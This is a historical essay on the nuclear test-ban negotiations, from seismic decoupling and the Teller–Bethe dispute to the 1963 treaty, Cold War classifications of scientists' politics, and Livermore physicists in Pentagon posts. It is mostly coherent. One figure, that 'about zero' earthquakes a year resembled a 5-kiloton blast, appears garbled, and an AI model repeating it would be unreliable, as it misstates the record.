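The best measurement of how much a cavity muffles an explosion came after the test ban negotiations. In 1966 American scientists set off Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton explosion, in a cavity that an earlier nuclear test had made in a Mississippi salt dome. They calculated that the cavity reduced the seismic signal by a factor of about 72, according to the National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). At a factor of 70, a 20-kiloton explosion would produce the seismic signal of one of about 0.29 kilotons.

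Both results are tiny, but the difference could matter. A formula that seismologists later derived from Nevada tests gives a magnitude of about 3.0 for 0.07 kilotons and about 3.5 for 0.29 kilotons, although it is only a rough guide at such small yields. Richards and Zavales estimate that the Geneva network could have reliably detected tremors down to a magnitude between 3 and 3.5. A cheater who achieved Latter's factor might therefore have escaped detection, while one who achieved Sterling's would have run a greater risk of being detected. Even if the network had detected such a faint signal, it would still have had to identify it as an explosion.

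Bethe was sceptical of decoupling at first, but his own analysis convinced him that the theory was right in principle. He and Latter presented it to the Soviet scientists at the 1959 talks. Bethe recalled that they "seemed stunned", since the theory implied that Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. One Soviet expert suggested that a cavity might even strengthen the signal. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviet scientists conceded after several meetings that the theory was valid, but said nobody had shown that it worked in practice. British tests with TNT had already given it some support. In 1960 Project Cowboy, a series of American chemical explosions in salt cavities, supported it further but indicated a decoupling factor below 300.

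The engineering was more doubtful than the theory. Garwin and von Hippel (2005), in *In Memoriam*, recount that Teller and his colleagues thought the Soviet Union could secretly build cavities 1,000 feet across and muffle explosions of up to 300 kilotons. The physicist who chaired a White House panel on testing in space, which included Bethe and Teller, later wrote in Forum on Physics & Society that the theory was "undeniably correct", but that a cheater would still have to dig a cavity more than 100 metres wide without being noticed and keep it from collapsing. The United States had trouble building a cavity even without having to hide the work. In 1962 it planned one for a 0.1-kiloton test that would take a year and cost $3.2 million, and by 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction.

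### Teller's case and Bethe's case

Teller argued that further testing would produce weapons that were less destructive and more useful for defence. A hydrogen bomb gets some of its energy from fission, which creates much of its fallout. In the late 1950s Teller and Lawrence promoted a "clean" bomb that would get 95 per cent of its energy from fusion. If they were right, a ban would prevent the research that could make fallout negligible. The idea appealed to military planners because existing weapons would have contaminated the European countries they were supposed to defend. The AEC also wanted clean explosives for digging harbours and canals.

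This was the weakest part of his case, because the technical requirements did not suit a small battlefield weapon. Richards and Zavales point out that a bomb could approach the 95 per cent figure only if its total yield was very large compared with that of its fission trigger, and that it would have to explode very high up to keep fallout low.

Teller made better arguments in a speech reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Goal of Peace* (1960). He thought it immoral to answer a limited attack by destroying a whole country. He argued that smaller warheads would allow smaller, more mobile missiles that could survive a surprise attack, so the United States would not have to threaten to strike first. He admitted that existing designs could provide the same protection, but only for many billions of dollars more. He also thought small nuclear weapons could help allies hold off larger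 Soviet armies. He believed that an open society would keep a ban while a closed one might cheat, and had earlier compared the problem to police trying to catch bootleggers.

Shortly after saying that monitors could identify underground explosions above 20 kilotons, he told his audience, "There are no technical methods to police a test ban." The claim was fair for small or well-hidden tests but overstated for tests in general.

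Bethe's case began with the American lead in weapons design. His 1958 panel thought that a mutual halt to testing would preserve this lead, while continued testing would let the Soviet Union catch up. The panel wrote in its report, published by the State Department, that secret tests could not significantly improve Soviet weapons, except those of small yield, without a great risk of discovery. Bethe also thought there was little left to learn from testing. In a public speech in January 1962, he said that people had grossly exaggerated its value (N.Z. Press Association, *'Value Of A-Tests Much Exaggerated'*).

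The evidence on this last point soon became less favourable to him. Early in 1962 he chaired a panel on the Soviet tests of the previous autumn. It found that Soviet weapons had become considerably more powerful for their weight, and concluded that the Soviet Union had done much of the preparatory research during the moratorium. It had therefore benefited from the pause without needing to test secretly. But the gains also supported his earlier warning that unrestricted testing would erode the American lead.

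By the end of 1959, the two men disagreed little about the basic physics of decoupling. They still differed on technical matters, especially how much designers could learn from more tests. Teller also maintained that the danger from fallout was practically zero, which many biologists and physicians disputed. Better measurements could at least narrow such differences.

Measurements could not settle how much undetected testing the United States should tolerate. Bethe wrote after the negotiations that "sometimes insistence on 100 percent security actually impairs our security", because refusing an imperfect ban meant accepting an unrestricted arms race. Teller feared that race less than he feared falling behind an opponent who cheated.

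Experts' views on inspections depended on both the physics of detection and their tolerance for risk. In February 1960 the United States proposed inspecting about 30 per cent of unidentified events. If a country secretly carried out five tests that each registered as an unidentified event, and inspectors chose events at random, they would have about an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of visiting at least one test site. Bethe could reasonably say that no government would take that gamble for a few small tests. But a decoupled explosion might never register, and then there would be no inspection. Someone who thought decoupling was practical could therefore accept Bethe's reasoning about deterrence and still reject the treaty.

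PSAC acknowledged this limit. In its paper for the December 1958 meeting, it told officials that the choice of threshold depended on the risk they found "acceptable", and that nobody could judge on technical grounds alone how well inspections would deter cheating.

### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

The two governments came closest to a wider ban in early 1960. The United States offered to prohibit all tests in the air and the sea, and underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which its experts estimated to be about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold in March but wanted a moratorium on smaller tests and would not agree to an inspection quota.

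Meanwhile, research was making a test ban look easier to verify. The Pentagon had started Project Vela, a seismology programme based on the Berkner panel's recommendations. By 1962 its scientists had found that earlier estimates, based on records from the 1930s, greatly exaggerated the number of Soviet earthquakes. Jacobson and Stein report that the expected number of unidentified Soviet events above magnitude 4.75 fell from between 60 and 100 a year to between 10 and 15. The United States reduced its demand for inspections from about twenty a year to between eight and ten. Khrushchev offered two or three, and the talks stalled in January 1963.

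In August 1962, the West had put forward two draft treaties. One banned all tests and required inspections, and the other banned all but underground tests and required no inspections. Khrushchev rejected both, but on 2 July 1963 he announced that he would accept a ban that exempted underground tests. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, as well as any underground test that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. It permitted other underground tests, so nobody had to decide whether seismographs could identify them. Each country would watch for violations with its own instruments.

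Teller urged the Senate to reject the treaty, saying it would give away the country's future safety and that the United States needed atmospheric tests to study the effects of weapons. Three years earlier he had said the country could stop atmospheric testing, even unilaterally. The huge Soviet tests of 1961 and 1962 gave him new grounds for concern, but his change of position also suited the laboratories. John Foster, the director of Livermore, opposed the treaty, while Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos supported it on condition that the government ran a vigorous underground testing programme. Bethe regretted that the treaty did not ban all tests but called it a useful first step.

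The Joint Chiefs of Staff also asked for extensive underground testing, well-equipped laboratories and readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and Kennedy agreed. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19, and it came into force in October.

### Influence on the treaty and damage to trust

The scientists clearly influenced the start of the negotiations. Eisenhower had made political talks conditional on technical agreement, and he proposed those talks one day after the Geneva experts agreed. He acted against the wishes of the Defense Department and the AEC, so without PSAC's support for a ban he might well have let the matter drop.

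Their influence on the final treaty is harder to establish. Garwin and Gottfried write that Teller and his associates "foiled" a wider ban with decoupling. The documents suggest that decoupling played a smaller role, strengthening opponents who already had other reasons to resist a full ban. In December 1958, before Latter presented his findings, the AEC proposed a ban confined to the atmosphere and gave the Hardtack results as a reason. Khrushchev's refusal to allow more than three inspections would have been a serious obstacle even without decoupling. Had he allowed more, Kennedy probably still would have lacked the votes in the Senate.

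The pessimists were wrong about detection, though few could have known it at the time. By the early 1970s it was apparent that about zero Soviet and Chinese earthquakes a year were indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. Romney had told Congress in 1959 that the number was between 100 and 500. First motion turned out to be an unreliable test, but in 1963 seismologists reported that earthquakes generally produce surface waves five to ten times as large as those from explosions whose other waves are the same size. This gave them a much better test, though too late for the negotiations. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963.

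PSAC's paper of December 1958 had warned that a ban confined to the atmosphere would probably do little to slow weapons development. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. The treaty did greatly reduce fallout, which had been the public's original concern.

The dispute did the most damage to trust between the two delegations. Fedorov asked Fisk whether Latter, who had written a book with Teller against a test ban, had come to help end testing or to prevent a ban. In the United States, Time's *The Atom* described the country's scientists as "at one another's throats". The AEC's mistaken figure of 250 miles for Rainier probably hurt its reputation, because the error favoured the policy it was known to want.

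Yet American officials did not give up on technical advice. Kennedy thought he needed the support of most scientists to get the treaty through the Senate, and Bethe kept his standing after publicly favouring a ban. His willingness to confirm decoupling and report Soviet gains probably helped, since neither finding served his cause. PSAC also released the Hardtack results in a White House statement in January 1959, even though they undermined an agreement the committee had done much to bring about.

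The government responded to the disagreement mainly by paying for more research. Barth calculates that Defense Department funding for seismology rose more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. The money improved the science considerably but also made academic seismologists dependent on a department that had opposed the test ban.

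## How Cold War observers classified scientists' political stances

The test ban dispute divided American physicists so publicly that, in the early 1960s, several writers tried to classify them. Some sorted scientists by the policies they wanted, and others by how they sought influence. Many people suspected that they could predict a scientist's technical conclusions from his politics.

### Gilpin's three schools

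Gilpin (1962), in *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, sorted scientists who had influenced nuclear policy into three schools. In his account, American scientists generally wanted international control of atomic energy in 1945. When the Cold War began, according to the Kirkus review of the book, a smaller group continued to pursue that aim whatever the consequences. A larger group reluctantly decided that the United States needed nuclear weapons to resist Soviet expansion. This group split over the hydrogen bomb after the Soviet atomic test of 1949.

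| | Control | Finite containment | Infinite containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | A rival that also needs to avoid nuclear war | An expanding power to resist, but one that might bargain | A closed society that could cheat on any agreement |
| Further weapons | Stop the arms race | Build enough to deter, with conventional forces for smaller wars | Keep developing them while the political conflict lasts |
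| Agreements | The first priority, with inspection | Worth seeking while building weapons | Safe only in an open world |
| Members | Leo Szilard, Linus Pauling, Eugene Rabinowitch | J. Robert Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe | Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence |

The scheme explains why people who agreed in 1947 that the country needed atomic bombs fell out so badly two years later. But Charles Ferguson, a former president of the Federation of American Scientists, points out in an article named after the book that no sharp line separated control from finite containment. In September 1947, for example, Oppenheimer told the National War College that the proposals for international control were sound but that the basis for them was disappearing.

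The name "infinite containment" is also a little unfair. Teller and Lawrence argued that countries could control nuclear weapons only in a completely open world, like the one envisaged in the Baruch Plan. Many in their school wanted to declassify nuclear secrets once peaceful countries had united to enforce the peace. Teller made openness the theme of his essay in the *Arms Control* issue of Daedalus (1960). He demanded more of an agreement than the control school did, which in practice ruled out every agreement on offer.

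The physicist William Davidon, a peace campaigner, attacked Gilpin's book in a review titled *Blind to Reality*. He complained that Gilpin had lumped Szilard, Pauling, the Federation of American Scientists and a pacifist society into one "control" school to dismiss them without analysis. He also rejected Gilpin's claim that scientists had become full partners in making policy, because other people decided which scientists to listen to and when. If you select only the dogs that bark at the right time, he wrote, you can show "that barking produces the sun rise". Davidon had a grievance, since Gilpin's scheme dismissed his own side, but he was right about selection, because a study of influential scientists leaves out everyone whom officials ignored.

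### Snow on closed politics

C. P. Snow, an English novelist who had trained as a scientist and recruited researchers for Britain's war effort, was more interested in how one scientist's view defeats another's. In lectures at Harvard in late 1960, published as *Science and Government*, he said that modern states left their most important choices to "a handful of men: in secret", as The New Atlantis quotes him. He said these men could not know at first hand what the choices depended on. Snow called this closed politics, which Sandford Borins defines as decisions that politicians and officials reach in confidence and then announce as settled. In open politics, leaders have to win over the public.

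Snow's example was the quarrel between two British scientists, Henry Tizard and Frederick Lindemann. Tizard chaired a government committee on air defence from the mid-1930s and gave radar priority. Lindemann, a friend of Winston Churchill, joined the committee and pressed for other devices. According to the Harvard Crimson's *Snow Gives First Godkin Lecture* (1960), Snow contrasted Tizard's closed politics inside the scientific bureaucracy with Lindemann's open politics in society and Parliament. Two members resigned over Lindemann's conduct, the minister re-formed the committee without him, and radar went ahead.

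When Churchill became prime minister in 1940, Lindemann came to power with him. In 1942 Lindemann circulated an estimate of how much German housing British bombers could destroy. Tizard thought the figure five times too high, but he no longer had the standing to stop the bombing policy. Snow says that the bombing survey after the war found the estimate ten times too high.

Snow concluded that no government should give one scientist that much power. As quoted in the blog post *Science and Government* (2011), he also wanted to keep out anyone prone to the "euphoria of gadgets" or the "euphoria of secrecy", which he blamed for 90 per cent of bad scientific choices. The percentage is rhetoric, and his history is one-sided because he relied heavily on Tizard's papers. Snow (1960) said in the first lecture that Tizard's family had lent them to him. The physicist R. V. Jones, a former student of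 Lindemann's, responded with a series of newspaper articles, now in the Zuckerman Archive.

Even so, Snow's scheme covers how scientists gained influence, which Gilpin's leaves out. Tizard and Lindemann both wanted to defend Britain and defeat Germany, so a classification by political aims would put them together. Their influence depended on whom the person in charge listened to, and the same closed system gave Britain both radar and the mistaken bombing estimate.

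### Wohlstetter on scientists' authority

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the Rand Corporation who had trained in mathematical logic, replied to Snow and other scientists in his 1963 Foreign Affairs article "Scientists, Seers and Strategy". He argued that skill in physics gives no authority on strategy. A physicist can calculate a bomb's blast, but whether a force deters an enemy also depends on costs, military operations and how the enemy responds. In his view, scientists who neglected these subjects but spoke as confidently as they would about their own field were acting as seers. Snow's prediction that nuclear war was certain unless countries disarmed was easy for him to criticize.

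The principle is hard to dispute, and some physicists accepted it. Patrick Blackett, a Nobel laureate who had worked on wartime operations and was a critic of Rand, wrote in *Studies of War* (1962) that nobody can usefully discuss even the purely military side of nuclear war without considering non-military facts such as rivalry between the armed services.

Wohlstetter showed that physicists needed more than physics to judge strategy, but the same principle applies to the strategists, because no discipline could settle strategic questions. Solly Zuckerman, a zoologist who had been chief scientific adviser to the British government, later called Rand's analysts "instant experts" who knew nothing of logistics or the limits of weapons. Wohlstetter rejected the charge in a letter to The New York Review of Books. In *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, the political scientist Philip Green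 made a related complaint about academic writing on deterrence, arguing that strategists' short-run calculations could make a policy look rational when it was irrational in the long run.

### Levine's map and Pielke's roles

In *The Arms Debate* (1963), the Rand economist Robert Levine arranged opinions along a horseshoe, with people who mainly feared war at one end and people who mainly feared communism at the other. He also separated those who wanted modest changes in policy from those who wanted to transform the system. The ends of the horseshoe are close together because the radicals at each end pursued a single goal and accepted large risks for it.

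The U.S. Naval Institute's 1966 article *Nuclear Weapons Debate* adopted a similar structure but sorted people chiefly by what they thought nuclear weapons were for. It placed Bethe between a school that wanted just enough weapons to deter an attack on the United States and one that wanted unilateral steps to reduce tension. It associated Herbert York, a physicist who had directed weapons research, with the idea that the country already had more than enough weapons. It placed Teller in the "forward strategy" school, which wanted to put pressure on the Soviet Union and keep improving weapons. The article warned that many people belonged in two schools.

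Roger Pielke, a political scientist, proposed a different kind of classification in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He described four roles that a scientist can choose, whatever his politics:

- A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no part in the decision.
- A science arbiter answers factual questions that officials ask.
- An issue advocate argues for one policy.
- An honest broker sets out the range of possible policies and leaves the choice to others.

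Pielke accepted open advocacy but objected to scientists who press for a policy while claiming to settle a factual question. He also thought a committee with varied views could act as an honest broker more easily than one person.

### Four physicists at two dates

Gilpin himself classified Szilard, Bethe and Teller. Most of the other entries below come from applying each scheme's definitions to what the four men were doing in 1952, when the United States first tested a hydrogen device, and in 1963, when the Senate debated the test ban treaty.

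| Scientist | Activity | Gilpin | Snow | Levine | Pielke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard, 1952 | Outside government, mainly in biology | Control | Open | Anti-war | Issue advocate |
| Szilard, 1963 | Raising money for candidates who favoured arms control | Control | Open | Anti-war | Issue advocate |
| Bethe, 1952 | Helping to build the hydrogen bomb | Finite in opinion, infinite in work | Closed | Middle | None fits |
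| Bethe, 1963 | Supporting the treaty after chairing secret panels | Finite | Both | Middle to anti-war | Arbiter on panels, advocate in public |
| Teller, 1952 | Promoting a second weapons laboratory | Infinite | Closed | Anti-communist | Issue advocate |
| Teller, 1963 | Testifying against the treaty | Infinite | Both | Anti-communist | Issue advocate |
| York, 1952 | Running that laboratory, Livermore | Infinite, judging by his work | Closed | Unclear | None fits |
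| York, 1963 | Supporting the treaty as a university chancellor | Finite | Open | Middle to anti-war | Issue advocate |

Szilard and Teller look consistent because the table starts in 1952. Szilard campaigned in 1939 for the research that led to the bomb, and Teller welcomed the Acheson–Lilienthal plan for international control in 1946. Szilard also worked outside open politics, meeting privately with Khrushchev for two hours in New York in 1960.

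Bethe is the hardest to classify. Gilpin's scheme describes his opinions well, but in 1952 he was building the weapon he had condemned. York (2005), in *Lecture by Herbert York*, discussed him together with Enrico Fermi, who had called the hydrogen bomb evil and also did weapons work. Pielke's scheme handles Bethe's later career better because it allows the same person to be an arbiter at one time and an advocate at another. But it has no category for a scientist who affects policy by making a weapon possible.

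York moved from one school of thought to another, and none of the schemes explains why. They describe a scientist's position at one moment, so they don't show whether he learned something new, moved to a job with different interests, or had held private doubts all along.

### Whether stance predicts technical judgement

The best evidence that politics influenced scientists' technical judgement comes from their views on scientifically unrelated questions. Teller, for example, played down both the danger of fallout and the chance of detecting small Soviet tests, although the health effects of radiation have no bearing on whether explosions can be told apart from earthquakes. Time reported that the AEC commissioner Willard Libby agreed with him about fallout, while the physicist Edward Condon predicted that many thousands would die of bone cancer and leukaemia. If opponents of a test ban worried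 little about fallout and doubted that tests could be detected, while supporters held the opposite views, a shared political preference is a likely reason. However, Teller is the only scientist whose views on both questions appear in Time's account, so it suggests this pattern without establishing it.

In another example from his review, Davidon criticised Gilpin for accepting technical claims that made a test ban look hard to police. He cited newer evidence that explosions in salt produced stronger seismic signals than scientists had claimed. The correction may have been sound, but a supporter of a ban would also have had reason to look for it.

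There is good evidence against a strong version of the claim. The 1949 committee thought the hydrogen bomb it opposed would probably work, and Bethe accepted decoupling although it hurt his cause. Gilpin himself found that all three schools believed the country's best minds would probably find a technical solution if one existed. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*, disputed the common view that Americans always overestimated future Soviet forces, and noted that people of very different political leanings had accepted that view. If he was right, those people shared a technical error that their politics cannot explain.

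The claim may also be circular. The Franck Report, which Ferguson treats as the origin of the control school, called for "actual and efficient controls", and anyone who asks for such controls presumably thinks they can work. If an observer places scientists in the school partly because they think inspection is feasible, then finding that its members think so adds no new information. Technical judgments can also shape political stances, since someone who sincerely concludes that cheating is easy has a good reason to oppose a treaty.

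A fair test of whether politics biased scientists' technical judgments would record their politics before a technical question arose. It would then collect their private numerical estimates on matters that later evidence could settle, such as how many Soviet earthquakes resemble a 5-kiloton explosion, and compare scientists with the same training, employer and access to secrets. If politics biased them, supporters of a test ban should have underestimated the number of such earthquakes and opponents should have overestimated it.

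How people are chosen matters more than how many there are. Suppose a researcher picks eight physicists, four who support a test ban and four who oppose it, and four of the eight say that small tests are detectable. If views on the ban and views on detection were unrelated, the chance that those four would be exactly the ban's supporters would be one in 70. Such a match would be strong evidence of a link if the researcher had picked four physicists at random from each side, but no evidence if he had picked them because they were famous for disagreeing.

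Gilpin wanted government to set scientists with opposing politics against one another, and favoured studies in which experts from inside and outside government worked together for months. His advice does not depend on whether scientists were politically biased, because these arrangements would expose ordinary mistakes as well as any bias.

### Criticism by later historians

Historians since 2000 have mostly undermined these schemes indirectly, by studying what they leave out. *Containing science* argues that when scientists gave technical reasons against nuclear weapons, the government promoted scientists who gave equally technical reasons for them. If so, officials helped create the famous pairs of opposing experts, and a scheme based on those pairs partly reflects whom the government chose to promote. The dissertation also finds that some scientists who objected on moral grounds had their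 loyalty questioned. That gave others a motive to present moral objections as technical ones, so their public statements are an unreliable guide to their technical beliefs.

Prominent advisers are also a poor sample of scientists. Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts that the mathematician Norbert Wiener refused in 1946 to give the Air Force a copy of a paper relevant to guided missiles. He was withholding his labour rather than proposing a plan for international control or a theory of containment. Thousands of less famous scientists took or avoided weapons jobs without publishing a view on the Soviet Union, and none of the schemes is much use for classifying them.

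Benjamin Wilson argues that the founders of arms control always wanted more weapons research. If he is right, the two schools disagreed more about deploying weapons than about developing them, which would weaken Gilpin's distinction between finite and infinite containment. *The emergence of cooperation*, a 1992 article, had already treated the American arms control experts as a single community that spread shared theories to other countries.

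David Edgerton has called Snow an "anti-historian" of the British state, a phrase that *The Anarchist and the Technocrat* takes up. Edgerton was criticising Snow's lecture on the "two cultures" of science and literature, which obscured how closely British government and science had worked together. The criticism also weakens the Tizard story, because a quarrel between two men reveals little about a state that employed a great many scientists. The historian Francis Gavin doubts the value of general schemes on principle. In *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy* (2019), he writes that good historians embrace context and things that do not generalise, and admits that policymakers find this deeply unsatisfying.

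## Weapons-laboratory physicists in senior defence posts

Herbert York, Harold Brown and John Foster were physicists who each ran the Livermore laboratory before directing research for the whole Defense Department. They held that post, the Pentagon's top technical job, one after another from 1958 to 1973. Members of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) could only advise against a weapon, but these three could refuse to develop it unless someone more senior overruled them.

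### A second weapons laboratory

Teller left Los Alamos in 1951, convinced that it was neglecting the hydrogen bomb, and he and Ernest Lawrence argued for a second laboratory. The AEC did not want one. According to Physics and History's *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020), Teller and Ernie Plesset, an analyst at Rand, gave a briefing that led to an invitation to address a subcommittee of the National Security Council. A senior Defense official wanted a second laboratory, and Acheson supported him. Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, gave way and turned to Lawrence to create it.

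Lawrence put York, a Berkeley physicist of about thirty, in charge. The laboratory opened at Livermore, California, on 2 September 1952 as a branch of Lawrence's own laboratory. Its staff first worked mainly on instruments for Los Alamos's hydrogen bomb tests but soon began designing weapons. They had instructions to pursue designs different from those at Los Alamos, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015).

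The competition between the two laboratories was sometimes petty. By Los Alamos's own account, its scientists were gleeful when Livermore's first two weapons tests failed. Livermore then made its name with small, high-yield warheads. In 1956 Teller astonished a naval conference by promising a small one-megaton weapon within five years, and Livermore then designed the warhead for Polaris, the Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile. Brown led the group working on the warhead's thermonuclear part, and Foster led the group working on its fission trigger.

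This work was good preparation for a senior Pentagon job. Livermore gave physicists in their twenties and thirties large budgets and hard deadlines, and they had to learn what a missile could carry and what the armed services wanted. They already had security clearances. After Sputnik the government needed people who could judge missiles and warheads together, and few civilians outside the two laboratories and the arms companies could.

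### The Director of Defense Research and Engineering

Acquisition Talk's *The Functionalist Takeover and the problem of organizational design in the DoD* (2020) explains that the Pentagon's original assistant secretaries, including those responsible for research, could act only through recommendations to the Secretary of Defense. The Defense Reorganization Act of 1958 created a Director of Defense Research and Engineering with line authority, the power to give orders. He supervised all the department's research and engineering, and could take direct control of work that the Secretary wanted to centralise.

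In practice, the director decided which proposals went forward. In space research, for example, the Army, Navy and Air Force could each pay for feasibility studies. The director reviewed these studies, and only the Secretary could turn one into a defence project, according to *Organizing for the Space Age* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The director also reviewed the services' research budgets, so he could keep a project small for years without cancelling it. A service that disagreed could appeal to the Secretary, the President or its supporters in Congress.

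| | York | Brown | Foster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore director | 1952–58 | 1960–61 | 1961–65 |
| Pentagon research director | 1958–61 | 1961–65 | 1965–73 |
| Best-known cuts | Nuclear-powered aircraft, B-70 bomber | Skybolt missile, Dyna-Soar space glider | None of comparable size |
| 1963 test ban treaty | Supported | Supported | Opposed |

### What they stopped and what they promoted

York inherited a project to build a nuclear-powered bomber, which could in theory stay in the air for days. Its reactor had to run very hot to propel the aircraft, and the crew's shielding was extremely heavy. York opposed building a prototype before engineers had a suitable reactor. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, the project had cost $1 billion without producing an aeroplane, and its supporters still said they were close to significant progress. Kennedy cancelled the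 project in March 1961.

York also favoured cutting the B-70 bomber because he thought long-range missiles would make it unnecessary. The B-70 was meant to reach the middle of Russia in under three hours at three times the speed of sound, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Gutting of the Valkyrie* describes its airframe of titanium, stainless steel and nickel alloy. Eisenhower's administration cut the programme to a single prototype in late 1959, but much of the money was restored during the 1960 election campaign, and Kennedy had to cut the programme again.

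Many of Eisenhower's other advisers had doubts about both aircraft, so the cuts might have happened without York. His influence is clearer with Saturn, a very large rocket that Wernher von Braun's team was building for the Army. In June 1959 York decided to cancel it because he saw no military use for a rocket of that size. NASA objected, and after a joint review in September he agreed to let the work continue. The team moved to NASA, where it built the rockets that took astronauts to the Moon. York was probably right that the military did not need Saturn. But his job gave him little reason to consider whether anyone else did, and his order could have ended the work if NASA had not intervened.

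Brown was equally willing to recommend cancelling weapons. In the summer of 1962 he advised Defense Secretary McNamara to end Skybolt, a ballistic missile that a bomber would launch in flight. Firing from a moving aircraft made accurate guidance harder, and the bomber would still be vulnerable on the runway. McNamara cancelled Skybolt that winter and caused a crisis with Britain, which had planned its nuclear force around the missile.

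A year later, Brown recommended replacing Dyna-Soar, a piloted space glider, with a small military space station, and McNamara agreed. Brown was right that the glider lacked a clear purpose, but the station had the same problem, because uncrewed satellites could do most of its work. President Nixon's administration cancelled it for that reason in 1969, before it had carried a crew.

Foster is known mostly for what he promoted, including MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. As a designer of small warheads, he was well placed to know that this would work. He also had ties to Livermore, which benefited because it designed the warheads for the first two American missiles of this type.

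Officials usually justified MIRVs as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, but Foster told the Senate in 1968 that the idea originally came from a wish to hit more targets than there were missiles. The United States kept deploying MIRVs after the 1972 ABM Treaty severely limited Soviet defences. Continuing a programme after its usual justification has weakened can be a sign of co-optation, but Foster had already given Congress the original reason.

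### The laboratory directors and Carter's test ban

Brown later ran the Air Force and then the California Institute of Technology. In 1977 President Carter made him Secretary of Defense, the first scientist to hold the post. Carter wanted a comprehensive test ban, which would extend the 1963 treaty to underground explosions. *Comprehensive Contradiction* (Leonard, 2012), a thesis based on declassified papers, reports that American, Soviet and British negotiators had agreed on 90 to 95 per cent of the text by the end of 1977.

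Opposition to a test ban was already strong inside the government. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980) records that they told Brown in March 1977 that a ban was not in the country's interest at the time. During 1978 the argument shifted from whether the Soviet Union would cheat to whether American weapons would keep working, as Kincade also noted in *Banning nuclear tests*. Warheads contain explosives and other materials that deteriorate with age. The laboratory directors, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore, said that without tests they could not maintain enough confidence in the stockpile.

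Supporters of a ban replied that the laboratories had rarely tested old weapons for reliability. Cyrus Vance, the Secretary of State, asked Carter why the laboratories had not run such tests routinely if they were "so critical". The Federation of American Scientists called the laboratories' reliability arguments "most misleading". In August 1978 Norris Bradbury, Agnew's predecessor at Los Alamos, joined Richard Garwin and J. Carson Mark, a former head of the laboratory's theoretical division, in a letter to Carter. They wrote that inspectors had almost always found defects by taking weapons apart, and that technicians could replace ageing parts with identical ones.

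This rebuttal was strong for weapons that the laboratories left unchanged, but weaker for new or modified warheads, which the Joint Chiefs also wanted. The argument about "reliability" was therefore partly about whether weapons development should continue.

Brown did not simply take his old laboratory's side. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Carter telling the British Prime Minister, James Callaghan, that Brown was willing to give up explosive tests while the agreement lasted, and that it was the Energy Secretary, James Schlesinger, who was worried. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee*, Brown argued at a White House meeting on 2 May 1978 for a treaty of fixed length with a declared plan to resume testing afterwards. He said this would make it easier to keep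 laboratory staff and win votes in Congress, and would put the burden of proof on those who wanted to extend the ban.

Carter had first sought a permanent ban. On 20 May he reduced it to five years but refused to allow kiloton-sized tests, and in July he accepted three years. Under the new instructions, which his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, set out in *Draft Presidential Directive/NSC*, Carter would tell the Senate that he intended to resume testing after the three years unless studies and other safeguards showed it was unnecessary. The instructions allowed only experiments with yields below 100 pounds of explosive.

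Agnew claimed much of the credit. He told Mulkin, in *The View from San Diego*, that Schlesinger had arranged for him and Batzel to spend almost two hours with the President, though he gave no date for the meeting. "Roger and I turned Carter around", he said, citing as evidence the number of enemies they had made. He also thought officials believed laboratory scientists because everyone knew they had nothing personal to gain.

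The written record suggests that the directors' meeting with Carter may have mattered less than the use other people made of their judgement. The directors had already influenced the debate by 2 May, when General David Jones, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, cited their opinion as one of his two reasons for opposing a ban. In July Carter's political advisers warned him that a fight over the test ban would endanger SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and Carter noted that SALT was more important. That gave him a sufficient reason to delay, regardless of the physicists' advice.

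The laboratories stood to gain from continued testing, even if their directors personally did not. Brown's remark about keeping staff shows that senior officials understood this. Donald Kerr, the Energy Department official who argued most persistently for continued testing, succeeded Agnew at Los Alamos in 1979. He may have been sincere, and his department was responsible for the weapons, but each of his jobs gave him reasons to value testing.

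### York as critic and negotiator

York left the Pentagon in 1961 to become a university chancellor in San Diego. In 1964 he and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, wrote in Scientific American that the arms race was giving the United States and the Soviet Union more military power but less security, and that the problem had no technical solution. He developed the argument in *Race to Oblivion* (1970), using the nuclear aircraft and the B-70 as examples. He thought the United States had often set the pace of the race. In his account, officials planned for the worst when intelligence was poor, and engineers and contractors exaggerated Soviet threats to sell expensive remedies. He also feared that faster missiles would leave so little time to respond that the decision to fight would pass from presidents to junior officers, and eventually to computers.

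York had already tried to cut these projects while in office, and his book extended that judgement of particular weapons to the system that produced them. He was unusually well placed to describe that system, but as a founder of Livermore he had also helped to build it. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Herbert York, 1986*, held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, he attributed the laboratory's founding to the Korean War and the first Soviet bomb.

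In 1979 Carter made York chief negotiator at the test ban talks in Geneva. York had little room to act, because Carter had already agreed with the Soviet foreign minister to finish SALT II first. The talks also stalled because the Soviets demanded ten seismic stations on British territory and Britain would accept only one. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the Senate never voted on SALT II, and the test ban talks ended in 1980 without a treaty. Carter's staff had by then drawn up plans to increase testing to about 20 explosions in 1982. According to a memorandum published by the State Department, the laboratories were to be ready to stop testing if a ban came into force.

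### Authority, selection and the laboratory

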